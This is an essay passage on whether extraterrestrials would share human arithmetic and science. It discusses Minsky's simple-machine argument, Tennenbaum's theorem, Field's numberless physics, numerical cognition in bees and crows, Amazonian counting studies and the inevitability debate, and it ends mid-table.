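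The results are different when each machine starts with a number. In the Wolfram Institute's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), every machine receives a whole number in binary and stops if its head moves to the right of its starting place. Whatever is then on the tape is the answer. Under these rules, the 4,096 machines compute 350 different functions, including 189 that have an answer for every input. The most common function, which 299 machines compute, returns the number unchanged. For some inputs, two of those 299 count through a very long series of binary numbers before returning to the original. An observer who watched the tape would probably call these two A-machines, but one who compared only input and output would say that they did nothing.

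The same survey contains a counterexample to the sparseness principle. Several two-state machines give identical answers for every input up to 26, but at 27 one gives 24 and the others give 0. A mind that had checked only the first 26 cases would have no warning of the difference. Minsky wrote only that simple processes with very similar products "tend" to be identical, which allows for exceptions. Among two-state machines that always give an answer, no such difference first appears at a larger input.

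Larger machines show what B-machines might look like. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, used a computer proof to settle which five-state machines eventually stop when started on a blank tape. Of the 181,385,789 machines they had to deal with, all the general methods failed on 13, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number is the sum of the previous two. Eleven, for example, is 8 + 3, written 10100. Another uses a disguised form of Gray code, a sequence of binary numerals in which only one digit changes at each step (000, 001, 011, 010, 110).

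Nobody designed these machines, and they are about as rare as Minsky would have predicted. But they use other notations for the same numbers. An alien who counted in Fibonacci numerals would agree with us about which numbers are prime. The evidence is biased, though, because mathematicians can recognise counting in a machine's behaviour more easily than a pattern they have no name for.

Blanchard and colleagues also mention a 25-state machine that will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes is false. So even a species that had never taken an interest in whole numbers would be asking questions about them, perhaps without realising it, if it built computers and asked which programs stop.

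### Simple in which language?

Minsky's argument depends on counting being simple for aliens as well as for us. The simplicity of an object, such as a string of digits, is usually measured by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language. In an 8-bit computer register, for example, 255 + 1 is 0, and counting higher takes extra circuitry, so clock arithmetic, which wraps around in this way, is simpler for that hardware than ordinary arithmetic.

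The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. Suppose T and U are two universal machines. Since U can imitate any machine, there is a fixed string of symbols, u, that makes it behave like T. An essay in the Talk.Origins Archive describes the construction: if the program p produces x on T, then u followed by p produces x on U. Writing K for the length of the shortest program, this gives

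K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + length of u

for every x. The same argument works in the other direction with another fixed string, so the two measures of complexity never differ by more than some constant c, however long or complicated x may be.

For a complicated object the constant hardly matters. If c is 1,000 bits, the length of a million-bit description might differ between two languages by a tenth of one per cent. But Minsky's argument is about the simplest ideas, and for these the constant can be larger than the description itself. It takes 12 bits to pick out one machine from 4,096, so the counting machine in the table has a 12-bit description. Minsky found a universal machine with only 28 lines in its table. Each line is one of 56 possible instructions, so the whole table takes about 163 bits. A translator that had to include this table would be more than thirteen times as long as the description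 of the counting machine.

If counting takes 12 bits in our language and some strange alternative takes 100, the theorem permits another language in which the lengths are reversed. Minsky's argument depends on languages agreeing about the shortest descriptions, but the theorem guarantees close agreement only for long ones.

He could reply that an alien's brain isn't an arbitrary computer, because it too evolved from simple beginnings under economic pressure. A language that made counting laborious would then have to be one that evolution could produce and selection would preserve. That is plausible, but it rests on the economics principle, which doesn't guarantee countable objects. A better reply would be to repeat the search in very different systems. Blanchard and colleagues note that people have studied the longest-running programs among machines that move on a two-dimensional grid, and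 in the lambda calculus, which has no tape or head. If counting were the first interesting thing to appear in every such system, it would be much harder to attribute the result to Turing's choice of design.

### Tennenbaum's theorem

A theorem that the American logician Stanley Tennenbaum presented in 1959 gives Minsky's idea of rigidity some firmer support. It concerns Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms cover zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. They also include a principle of induction, by which a property holds for every number if it holds for zero and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next.

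Any collection of objects that satisfies the axioms is a "model" of them. The ordinary numbers are the standard model, but other models contain all the ordinary numbers plus some that are larger than any of them. We can show this by adding to the axioms an unknown number k and an endless list of conditions: k is greater than 0, k is greater than 1, k is greater than 2, and so on. For any finite part of the list, some ordinary number meets every condition. By a basic theorem of logic, some model of the axioms must then contain a number that meets the whole list, and that number can't be an ordinary one.

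The axioms alone don't determine which numbers one is talking about, so an alien could in principle accept all of them and mean something else. But *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) explains that the standard model is the only computable one, meaning that ordinary numbers can serve as labels for its elements and a computer can do the arithmetic on the labels. In any other model whose elements can be put in a list, no program can carry out either addition or multiplication.

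The proof uses a task that no computer can do. Some programs stop and print 0, some stop and print 1, and others do neither. The task is to sort all programs into two boxes, with every program that prints 0 in the first and every program that prints 1 in the second. The others can go in either box. If a program could do this, someone could write another program that found out which box it had been put in and then printed the wrong digit for that box. A non-standard model with computable addition would make the task possible, as follows.

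1. Give each program its own prime number. For any number n, take the first n programs, pick out those that print 0 within n steps, and multiply their primes together to get a number c. The prime of a program that prints 0 in that time divides c, and the prime of one that prints 1 doesn't. Peano's axioms prove that there is such a c for every n.
2. In a non-standard model, let n be one of the extra numbers. Since n is larger than every ordinary number, the resulting c gives the right answer for every program that ever prints 0 or 1.
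3. A computer that could add in this model could test whether a prime such as 5 divides c. It would search for a number q such that q + q + q + q + q, plus a remainder between 0 and 4, equals c. The axioms guarantee that it will find one.
4. The computer could therefore sort all the programs, which is impossible.

If aliens can carry out addition, and their addition obeys Peano's axioms, their numbers are the same as ours. This result is stronger than anything Minsky got from his search because it covers machines of every size and doesn't rely on a measure of simplicity.

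Applying the theorem to minds requires assuming that alien thought does nothing a computer couldn't do, and that the aliens accept the axioms, including induction. It is hard to tell from anyone's behaviour whether they accept induction, because any creature only ever adds a finite number of pairs. With weaker axioms, the standard model may not be the only computable one. In 1964 the British logician John Shepherdson described a computable non-standard model for a system with a very restricted form of induction. The theorem also doesn't explain why a species would take up arithmetic.

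It also depends on treating addition and multiplication as the basic operations. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, constructed a theory that has a computable non-standard model but is equivalent to Peano arithmetic, meaning that each theory can define all the other's terms. Its only basic notion is a relation S between three objects, and a computer can check whether S holds for any particular three in that model. But recovering familiar mathematics requires definitions such as "x is a member of y if S(x, y, z) holds for every z", and a computer can't check infinitely many values of z.

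Aliens who started from S might therefore have a usable mathematics that was formally equivalent to ours but about different objects, although they still couldn't add in it. S is also very contrived, and it is hard to imagine a creature discovering it before counting. Pakhomov also proved that if the theory has to match every true statement about the ordinary numbers, and not only those that follow from Peano's axioms, no choice of basic notions will give it a computable non-standard model.

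### How far the argument reaches

Minsky worked out his argument only for arithmetic. He suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were isolated in the same way, and his intuition was that sparseness would support even the social scenes in Lincos. He also hoped it might cover enough simple economics to let humans and aliens arrange trade. But he warned that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet seems easy to us because the brain does the hard work without our noticing, and some aliens might find our ability to stand astonishing.

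He accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways. The machine surveys suggest that it fails quite soon. With three states instead of two, the number of machines rises from 4,096 to 2,985,984, and the Wolfram Institute's count of functions with an answer for every input rises from 189 to about 18,000. Most physical theories are far more complicated than a three-state machine, so agreement about counting is weak evidence that aliens would share them.

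Minsky also thought that his arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. Their later concerns might be unintelligible to us, and he could only hope that they still had some of the mechanisms they once used to keep track of space and time. This is a problem for anyone listening for signals, because humans have had radio for little more than a century, so any civilisation we hear from is likely to be much older than ours. Such a civilisation may have little interest in arithmetic, but it would have good reason to start there if it wanted beginners to understand it.

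## Could there be a mathematics without numbers, or one we would not recognise?

Minsky's machines all worked on a tape already divided into cells, so they had separate things to deal with from the start. The British mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined a mind that had none. In *Creation v Discovery* (Times Higher Education, 1995), he reviewed a book of conversations in which another mathematician, Alain Connes, argued that whole numbers and circles exist independently of any mind. Atiyah asked readers to suppose that intelligence had arisen in a vast, solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific. It would feel motion, temperature and pressure but never meet an individual object, so there would be "nothing to count".

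The jellyfish might still have a mathematics. In an interview recorded in 1997, *Did we invent number theory?*, Atiyah said that the jellyfish's basic ideas would be measurement, volume and pressure, and that it would find geometry natural. The sparseness principle doesn't rule this out, because it is about what a mind finds when it searches through simple step-by-step processes, and the jellyfish may never do so.

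The economist Steven Landsburg thought the story showed the opposite of what Atiyah wanted. In *jellyfish math* (The Big Questions, 2010), he replied that the Earth would still have exactly one moon, and two would still be a prime number, whether or not the jellyfish knew it. This is a good defence of the truth of arithmetic, but Atiyah was talking about where its concepts come from. He held that people create the concepts and then discover the connections between them. For example, anyone who has the idea of whole numbers can discover that 3 × 5 = 5 × 3 by arranging 15 objects in a rectangle. So Atiyah could doubt that all aliens count while agreeing that those who do will get the same results as us.

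### Whole numbers in moving water

The jellyfish's world includes discrete events, since waves pass one at a time and a real jellyfish swims by repeated pulses of its bell. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer thought that arithmetic needs only the experience of time, in which one moment gives way to another while the mind still remembers the first. If he was right, any creature with a memory would have a first example of the number two.

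Whole numbers also appear in the shape of a current. Suppose the jellyfish swims once round a closed loop in a flat layer of water, noting the direction of a steady current as it goes. The current points the same way at the end of the loop as at the start, so its direction must have made a whole number of full turns. The number is 1 for a loop round the still centre of an eddy. It is −1 for a loop round a saddle, a still point where two streams meet head-on and part sideways, because the direction turns once the opposite way.

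The number for a loop that encloses several still points is the sum of their separate numbers. Two eddies that spin the same way have a saddle between them, so a loop round all three gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as for one large eddy. Small changes in the current don't affect the total, since a whole number can't change gradually. Atiyah knew this kind of mathematics well. His best-known result, the Atiyah–Singer index theorem, shows how to use the topology of a smooth shape to calculate a whole number that is defined by counting the solutions of certain equations on that shape.

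This shows that whole numbers can be found in a continuous world, but not that the jellyfish would notice them. People watched eddies for thousands of years before Henri Poincaré worked out the rule about still points in the 1880s, even though they already knew how to count.

It is also hard to see how a solitary jellyfish could have evolved intelligence, because natural selection needs many individuals that live, die and leave offspring. Whiteson's plasma beings are a less extreme case, since they could have evolved in large numbers without ever needing to count themselves.

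### Mathematics as bodily metaphor

The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued in more detail that mathematics reflects its makers. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they start with abilities that human infants have, such as telling two things from three at a glance. They argue that people extend these abilities by treating numbers as something more familiar. In one metaphor, numbers are collections of objects, and adding means putting two collections together. In another, numbers are places along a path, and adding means walking further.

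The metaphors lead to different extensions of arithmetic. Someone who thinks only of collections will find zero awkward, because a collection of nothing hardly seems to be a collection, and negative numbers absurd. On a path, zero is where the walk begins, and negative numbers are places behind it. Multiplying by −1 becomes a half-turn, which swaps the two directions. Two quarter-turns make a half-turn, so a quarter-turn can represent the square root of −1. Minsky's three-signed numbers use a third of a turn in the same way. Lakoff and Núñez propose that people understand infinity by imagining that an endless process has a final result, as everyday processes do.

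If this is right, creatures that neither walk nor handle objects might have started from other metaphors and extended arithmetic in other directions. But the human metaphors agree wherever they overlap. Piling up stones and pacing along a path have little in common physically, yet both make 2 + 3 equal 5, which would be a remarkable coincidence if arithmetic came only from bodily habits. Lakoff and Núñez themselves reject the idea that mathematics is arbitrary or merely a social convention. Their account seems strongest as an explanation of which mathematics people find natural.

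One of these mental habits, people's tendency to imagine small numbers on the left and large ones on the right, may not be specifically human. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* reports that honeybees trained on one number, then shown the same new number on both sides, tended to go left if it was smaller than the trained number and right if it was larger. Pitt, Casasanto and Piantadosi (2023), in *No clear evidence for an innate left-to-right mental number line*, accept that the bees turned in different directions but offer another explanation. A display with more dots has a finer pattern, and in many species one side of the nervous system handles fine patterns better than the other.

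### Gravity without numbers

The American philosopher Hartry Field went further than Atiyah and denied that numbers exist. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam had argued that we should believe in numbers because our best physics needs them. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Field tried to show that physics doesn't need them by rewriting Newton's theory of gravitation without referring to numbers.

Field began with geometry, where David Hilbert had already shown in 1899 how to do most of the subject using relations between points. Field used the relations "y is between x and z" and "x is as far from y as z is from w", the second of which geometers call congruence. To say that b is twice as far from a as c is, we would normally measure both distances and divide. Field instead says that c is between a and b and equally far from both. Saying "three times as far" takes two intermediate points, and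 so on.

Gravity needs more than distances. In the usual version of Newton's theory, every point has a number called the gravitational potential, and bodies accelerate in the direction in which it falls most steeply. The potential φ depends on the density of matter ρ through the equation

∇²φ = 4πGρ

which says, roughly, that the denser the matter at a point, the further the potential there lies below the average of its immediate surroundings. Field replaces the potential with comparisons. The potential at one point may be between the potentials at two others, or the difference between one pair of points may equal the difference between another pair. He treats density in the same way. The equation then becomes a statement about any two places: the shortfalls in potential stand in the same ratio as the densities. Nobody has to give a value for G, which depends on the choice of units anyway.

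Field proved that if space and time obey his axioms, we can reintroduce numbers by giving each point coordinates so that "between" and "congruent" match ordinary equations. He also argued that numbers never lead to new conclusions about the physical world but only provide a shortcut. For example, suppose there are exactly two tables with exactly three cups on each. Multiplication gives six cups, but logic can reach the same conclusion without numbers. "Exactly two tables" means that there is a table, and another that isn't the first, and that every table is one of these. "Exactly six cups" can be written as a much longer sentence of the same kind.

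Skeptical Inquirer (2026) takes Field's work as a sign that core parts of mathematics may be more like human mental shorthand than part of how the universe works. Critics have doubted that Field removed the mathematics. His theory assumes infinitely many points of space and time, arranged exactly like the real numbers, and Michael Resnik objected that these points are too much like numbers to count as an alternative to them. David Malament doubted that the method would extend to quantum mechanics, which describes a system by a vector in an abstract space rather than by quantities at points.

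The whole numbers are also easy to recover. An alien physicist with Field's theory could choose two points, O and I, and mark off the distance between them again and again along a line. To count, the alien needs only to notice that the resulting points are in order, that each has a next one, and that they never come back to O.

A mathematics could include geometry without a general concept of whole number. The logician Alfred Tarski devised a version of Euclid's geometry that has only points, betweenness and congruence. One can state in it that a point is five equal steps from O, or five million, but not that it is "some whole number of steps from O". Any set of points on a line that can be defined in its language consists of finitely many isolated points and unbroken stretches, whereas the whole-number points are isolated and infinitely many. Tarski also found a mechanical procedure that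 decides whether any statement in this geometry is true. An intelligence that used only this system would have a large part of school geometry but no theory of prime numbers, and it could not state problems like Goldbach's conjecture.

Field's physics needs more than Tarski's geometry because it also refers to regions, which can be any collection of points. Regions allow the whole numbers to be defined again, as the smallest region that contains O and, for every point in it, the point one step further on. Stewart Shapiro pointed out in 1983 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem therefore applies to Field's theory. Some true statement about those steps can't be derived from Field's axioms but can be proved using set theory, so in that case mathematics does more than shorten deductions. Field responded that the statement still follows from his axioms, even though no one can derive it. His critics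 replied that the strong logic behind this sense of "follows" is itself a kind of mathematics.

### When different beginnings lead to the same place

An alien's arithmetic would be the same whether it got its whole numbers from waves, eddies or equal steps. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all systems of a certain kind have the same structure. Each has a first item and a next item after every one, never reaches the same item by two routes, and contains only items that we can reach by starting at the first and going on. We can match the items of any two such systems one by one, and the primes will fall in the same places.

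A reader of The Big Questions suggested that the jellyfish could build such a system from itself, letting 1 be the jellyfish, 2 the set that contains the jellyfish, 3 the set that contains that set, and so on. Ernst Zermelo built the numbers in a similar way in 1908, starting with the empty set. John von Neumann later made each number the set of all the smaller ones. In von Neumann's version 0 is a member of 2, but in Zermelo's it isn't, though this difference doesn't affect arithmetic.

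Dedekind's result doesn't extend to all of mathematics, and humans have already produced an exception. Brouwer refused to accept "A or not A" until someone could say which was true. In his mathematics, every function that has a value at each point of a line segment is continuous, meaning it never jumps. Most mathematicians would offer as a counterexample the function that is 0 to the left of the midpoint and 1 from the midpoint onward. Brouwer answered that this rule doesn't give a value for every number, because if we are still calculating a number digit by digit, we may never find out which side of the midpoint it is on.

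The two schools disagree much less about arithmetic. In 1933 Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a translation that turns every theorem of ordinary arithmetic into one that Brouwer's followers accept. For example, it replaces "A or B" with "A and B are not both false". The serious disagreement is about the continuum. The jellyfish's mathematics would begin there, so we might find it hard to discuss mathematics with it.

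### Approximate quantity in animals

On Earth, a sense of quantity is much more common than arithmetic. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* describes evidence from humans and other species of two systems for judging quantity. One represents sets of up to about four items, while the other estimates larger sets with an error that grows with their size. The second system depends on the ratio between sets, so telling 20 from 40 is about as easy as telling 2 from 4, while telling 39 from 40 is hopeless.

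Some animals need very little experience to compare quantities. In *Quantity discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish suggests hardwired numerical abilities*, larvae that could approach either two bars or four spent about 63 per cent of their time near the four. They still preferred the four when both groups spread over an equal area, though less strongly, at 58 per cent.

Crows have brain cells that respond to number. In a 2015 study, Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder trained carrion crows to judge whether two displays of one to five dots had the same number. Many cells in the crows' forebrains fired most strongly for one particular number, whatever the dots looked like, and less for numbers further away. Nieder and other colleagues later found such cells in crows without any training in number. Monkeys have similar cells, although the forebrains of birds and primates have a very different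 structure and their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. This is good evidence that evolution favours some sense of number. But a cell that fires most strongly for four also fires for three and five, and the responses become less precise as the numbers grow.

A species that never got beyond this could still compare herds, harvests and distances. It would have something like the "anumerical" arithmetic that Rescher imagined for aliens.

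### Can bees add and subtract?

Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019) make the boldest claim for exact arithmetic in a brain very different from ours, in *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction*. They trained 14 free-flying honeybees to enter a Y-shaped maze. Each bee first saw a display of one, two, four or five shapes, then flew on and chose between two more displays. The correct choice had one more shape than the first display if the shapes in the first display were blue, and one fewer if they were yellow. The bee got a drop of sugar solution for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a mistake.

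After 100 of these choices, the researchers tested the bees without rewards on a new shape and a new starting number, three. A bee that chose at random would have been right half the time.

| Starting display | Correct choice | Wrong choice | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blue | 4 | 5 | 72.1% |
| 3 blue | 4 | 2 | 66.4% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 1 | 63.6% |
| 3 yellow | 2 | 4 | 67.9% |

Each bee made ten choices in each test, so the first figure represents 101 correct choices out of 140, well above chance. It also rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the bees had learned to choose the largest display after blue and the smallest after yellow, because they would then have chosen five over four and one over two.

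The four tests don't rule out a less simple explanation, that the bees took blue to mean "a little more than before" and yellow to mean "a little less". A bee following these rules would pass all four without any idea of exactly one. *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* limits the claim to adding and subtracting one and leaves larger sums to further research. According to the review *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer asked for a more demanding test using problems with the same answer, such as 4 − 1 and 2 + 1, so that experimenters could compare the two operations fairly.

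The more serious dispute is whether bees respond to number at all. Displays with more shapes usually differ in other ways too. If the total black area stays the same, for instance, four equal squares have twice as much edge as one. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) used displays from an earlier study by Howard's group, in which bees had seemed to treat zero as less than one. They trained ten bees to choose the display with more shapes and ten to choose the one with fewer. When tested on new shapes, the bees chose correctly 71.3 per cent of the time.

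MaBouDi and colleagues then separated number from the other cues. When two displays each had two shapes, bees trained on "more" preferred the one with more edge, a wider spread and a finer pattern. When a display of two shapes had more of these features than a display of three, only 36.7 per cent of choices followed number. The researchers also built a model with nine neurons that responded only to spatial frequency (how fine a pattern is). It reproduced the results of the zero study, although nothing in it represented number.

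Howard and several of her original co-authors replied in Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), *Stimuli that fit*. They argue that the earlier calculations left out the coarse patterns that bee vision depends on, and so may have created a false link between number and spatial frequency. When they redid the calculations for the displays as a bee would see them, the results pointed to a real sense of number. This is a reasonable objection to the nine-neuron model, but it doesn't obviously explain why MaBouDi's bees preferred two shapes to three, since those displays also differed in edge and spread. The dispute bears only indirectly on the addition experiment, which used different displays.

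A stronger test would change the sense as well as the picture. MaBouDi and colleagues mention monkeys that saw a series of shapes mixed with tones and then chose a display with as many squares as there had been shapes and tones combined. A tone has no edges, so number is about the only thing the series and the display have in common.

### Bees as model aliens

The bee researcher Scarlett Howard and the physicist Andrew Greentree, who both worked on the addition study, have proposed bees as stand-ins for extraterrestrials. Their Monash Lens article, *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*, describes a paper in the journal *Leonardo* based on experiments from 2016 to 2024. They estimate that the ancestors of bees and humans separated more than 600 million years ago, and bees have fewer than a million neurons. They argue that if two such different brains can both do mathematics,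 mathematics might serve as a universal language. They leave open whether species would develop different versions of it, like dialects.

The comparison is better evidence about whether unusual brains can learn something about number than about whether they would come up with it themselves, since humans chose the problem, drew the separate shapes and rewarded the bees with sugar for correct answers. Bees also aren't much like Atiyah's jellyfish, because they regularly encounter separate objects as they fly from flower to flower.

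Howard and Greentree suggest that bees able to add one could in theory represent all the whole numbers. But they would have to use each answer as the start of the next problem, as Minsky's counting machines do, and no bee has shown that it can do this. Pahl, Si and Zhang (2013), in *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*, found it striking that, across many different methods, insects failed to tell apart numbers greater than four. In later experiments that used quinine as a punishment, bees got somewhat past this limit. In Apimondia's *Honey Bees Math Skills* (2026), a researcher credits bees only with "counting-like abilities", and says that keeping track of landmarks on the way to food isn't full counting in an abstract sense.

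Bees may not need a concept of number to do as well as they do. *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (Vasas and Chittka, 2018) showed that four simulated neurons could estimate the number of items in a display from what a bee sees as it flies past them in turn. The flight path turns the picture into a series of events, so the network only has to keep a running total. The same method would work for a jellyfish keeping track of waves.

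### People with few number words

Some human languages have no words for exact large numbers, so researchers can study their speakers to separate estimation from arithmetic. The Munduruku of Brazil have number words only up to about five and use some of these loosely. In 2004 Pierre Pica, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported tests of 55 speakers. In one test, they watched two groups of dots go into a can and judged whether the total was more or less than a third group. They did this about as well as French people, even with dozens of dots.

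Exact subtraction was much harder for them. The participants saw some dots go into the can and some come out, and had to say how many were left. The answer was never more than two, but they made more mistakes as the starting number rose. Howard and colleagues cite this research as evidence that addition and subtraction don't require language. It does support that claim for approximate sums and very small exact ones, but it suggests that number words, or something that does the same job, make a great deal of difference to larger exact sums.

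The Pirahã, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have even fewer number words. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that they had trouble matching sets of more than two or three objects exactly. In 2008 Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues repeated some of his tests with 14 adults. An experimenter laid out a row of spools of thread, and the participant had to lay out the same number of balloons. With the spools in view, the participants were almost always right, even for sets of up to ten. They made many more mistakes when the experimenter hid the spools or dropped them one by one into a can.

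The same researchers asked Pirahã speakers to describe a growing set of spools and then a shrinking set. The speakers used *hói*, which earlier researchers had translated as "one", for a single spool when the set was growing. But when the set was shrinking from ten, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six. So the word seems to mean something like "few", and the language may have no word for exactly one.

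These people understood exact matching, because they could match two sets when both were in front of them. They lacked a way to keep an exact number in mind once the objects were gone. Frank and colleagues therefore described number words as a "cognitive technology", a tool that people invent and pass on. The samples were small, and the participants had little experience of school or of tests like these, which may have lowered their scores. Still, everyone in these studies had a human brain and lived among separate objects, and that wasn't enough to give them exact arithmetic.

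An intelligent species could therefore have our sense of quantity and still have to invent counting. It might need counting less if it had another way to preserve quantities. Someone can carry an exact number from one place to another by tying one knot in a cord for each object. They can also use a plain cord to carry a length without saying how long it is, as with Field's congruence.

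## Does living in one universe lead to one science?

Anyone who listens for a radio signal from another star has to choose a frequency before they can decode any arithmetic in it. Purcell (1960), in *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space*, compared this to two people who want to meet in New York but have had no chance to agree on a place. Both would try one of two or three obvious spots, such as Grand Central Station. He thought the radio spectrum had only one such spot, the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, which he said was a thousand times more prominent than any other radio frequency in the galaxy. Aliens would have known about the line for centuries, and would know that we know about it too.

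Purcell expected a conversation with extraterrestrials to begin with mathematics, physics, astronomy and inorganic chemistry. He was less sure about organic chemistry, which might have developed differently elsewhere. Some of this common ground comes from being close together, since the Milky Way looks much the same from a few hundred light years away. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Sagan allowed that aliens might see the universe differently, but Kukla quotes him as saying that we have "the universe around us, science and mathematics" in common with a distant civilisation.

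Baker (2016), in *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?*, a blog essay on Kukla's paper, sets out the one world, one science argument in three steps:

1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere.
2. So human science and alien science will share at least some content.
3. This shared content will give the two sides enough common ground to communicate.

Nobody claims that living in one universe logically guarantees one science, so the dispute is about how likely a shared universe makes a shared science. The argument doesn't require much overlap, since one shared fact about hydrogen is enough for choosing a frequency.

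### Rocks and the rules of baseball

The Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg made a much bolder prediction in *Sokal's Hoax* (1996). The physicist Alan Sokal had just tricked a journal of cultural studies into publishing a parody, and Weinberg responded by arguing against people who regard scientific laws as social products. He held that the laws of physics are real in much the same sense as the rocks in a field, not as the rules of baseball are. People made up the rules of baseball, but they can be wrong about a law of physics, just as they can stub a toe on a rock they hadn't noticed. If we ever translate the scientific works of another planet, he wrote, "we will find that we and they have discovered the same laws".

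Weinberg's full view was more qualified than that sentence. He accepted that people create the language in which they state laws, and that outside influences may affect which questions they ask. He also thought that no known law is exactly true everywhere, except perhaps the general principles of quantum mechanics. His example of a lasting law was Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which reached their present form only after decades of work by Oliver Heaviside and others. The equations hold only for weak fields that change slowly, but he expected them to remain valid indefinitely within those limits.

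The prediction is therefore about laws that both sides have looked for, so aliens who had never studied electricity wouldn't contradict it. Weinberg also assumes that translation is possible, so his argument can't support Sagan's, which relies on shared laws to make translation possible. Weinberg's evidence from Earth is that physicists of every nation, race and gender understand the laws in the same way, but this evidence is weaker because they all learned from much the same textbooks.

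In *Thomas Kuhn, Rocks and the Laws of Physics*, the American philosopher Richard Rorty (1997) quoted Weinberg's prediction but attacked its assumption that true statements correspond one-to-one to "aspects of objective reality". He asked what "This rock is hard to move" corresponds to, given that a stronger neighbour may move the rock easily. He also imagined a theologian who says that the will of God is far more like a rock than like the rules of baseball, and that misreading it feels like stubbing a toe. In Rorty's view, Weinberg's long experience of physical laws proves no more than the theologian's experience of moral ones.

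The comparison shows that a feeling of resistance is poor evidence, and it suggests that independent agreement would be better. If people on two planets had never been in contact but agreed in detail about God's will, the theologian would have a much stronger case. The case for Maxwell's equations would likewise be much stronger if aliens had them too, and Rorty gave no reason to expect that they wouldn't. He did point out that people who want only accurate predictions can easily choose between theories, though predictive accuracy would once have favoured Ptolemy over Copernicus. Aliens who wanted something else from a theory might choose differently even with the same data.

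Weinberg answered in *The Revolution That Didn't Happen* that he had added "whatever that is" because he had never claimed to know exactly what "real" means. He also gave a reason to expect convergence, comparing the progress of physics to evolution running backward, with separate branches merging into a common ancestor. Optics merged with electricity and magnetism in Maxwell's time, and physicists later combined the result with theories of other forces in the Standard Model. If theories generally merge as they improve, civilisations that started with different branches of physics could arrive at the same theory. But physicists have not yet combined gravity with the other forces, and Weinberg could only hope that they would.

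### Did physics have to turn out as it did?

The philosopher Ian Hacking (2000) made the issue more precise in *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, asking whether, if the results of an investigation are correct, any other successful investigation of roughly the same subject would "at least implicitly contain or imply the same results". Because implying the results is enough, aliens needn't have written down Maxwell's equations, as long as someone could derive them from what the aliens did write.

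People who answer yes are called inevitabilists, and their opponents contingentists. In *Science, Contingency and Ontology*, Pickering (2009) reports Hacking's example of the inevitabilist view, that anything like physics must eventually arrive at Maxwell's laws. Pickering, a contingentist, has argued that twentieth-century physics could have been just as successful without quarks if physicists had kept their older detectors and the experiments that went with them. In *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, Aylward points out that the answer need not be the same for all of science. Maxwell's equations might be inevitable even if quarks are not.

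Human history can't settle whether aliens would share our science. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* treats alien science as the extreme case of a separate question, whether every science as successful as ours must resemble it. Even if human beings, with their senses and brains, could only have arrived at the physics they have, a species with other senses might arrive at a different physics that worked equally well.

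Quantum mechanics shows how both camps could be partly right. In the physicist David Bohm's 1952 version, an electron always has a definite position and is guided by a wave that obeys Schrödinger's equation. If the electrons in an experiment start out distributed according to the usual quantum probabilities, the wave keeps them distributed that way, so Bohm's version predicts the same results as the standard one. The standard version uses the same equation, but in it an unmeasured electron has no definite position. The philosopher James Cushing argued that Bohm's version could have become the standard one if events in the 1920s had gone a little differently.

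Cairns (2021) concludes that the two camps don't really disagree here. Contingentists such as Cushing say that the picture of what exists could have been different, while inevitabilists such as Weinberg say that the experimental results and Schrödinger's equation could not have been. These claims are compatible, so aliens might share our equation and still think we are badly mistaken about electrons.

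Hacking assumes in his question that the two investigations have roughly the same subject. So even if the inevitabilists are entirely right, aliens might not have investigated anything that humans have.

### The selection problem

Kukla mentions two more familiar objections to the argument but relies on neither. Extreme social constructivists hold that different societies don't inhabit one world with one set of laws, and aliens may also sort the world into different concepts. Kukla grants that the laws are the same everywhere and that the inhabitants of a planet near the star Aldebaran have concepts much like ours. But neither they nor we know all the scientific truths, and the truths they know may not include any of ours. Kukla calls this the selection problem.

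He puts it in terms of probability. Let X be the hypothesis that the two sciences have no overlap, or next to none, and let O be the hypothesis that they overlap. X and O can't both be true, so

p(X) + p(O) ≤ 1

Someone who gives O a probability of 0.8 must therefore give X at most 0.2. Kukla holds that we have no evidence that X is likely or that it is unlikely. If so, nobody is justified in limiting X to 0.2, and therefore nobody is justified in giving O 0.8. Being agnostic in this sense means giving no probability at all, rather than giving each side one half. For the same reason, a sceptic is not justified in claiming that overlap is improbable.

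But the same inequality implies that anyone with a good reason to expect overlap also has a good reason to think X unlikely, and needn't be agnostic about either. The objection therefore depends less on the inequality than on whether such a reason exists.

### An illustration with a million truths

How much knowledge we would share with aliens could depend on how many truths there are to know. Suppose, for illustration, that humans and aliens each know a million truths, drawn at random from a total of N. The chance that the aliens know any particular one of our truths is 10⁶/N, so the expected number of shared truths is 10⁶ × 10⁶/N, or 10¹²/N.

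| Truths in total (N) | Expected number shared | Chance of sharing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | practically certain |
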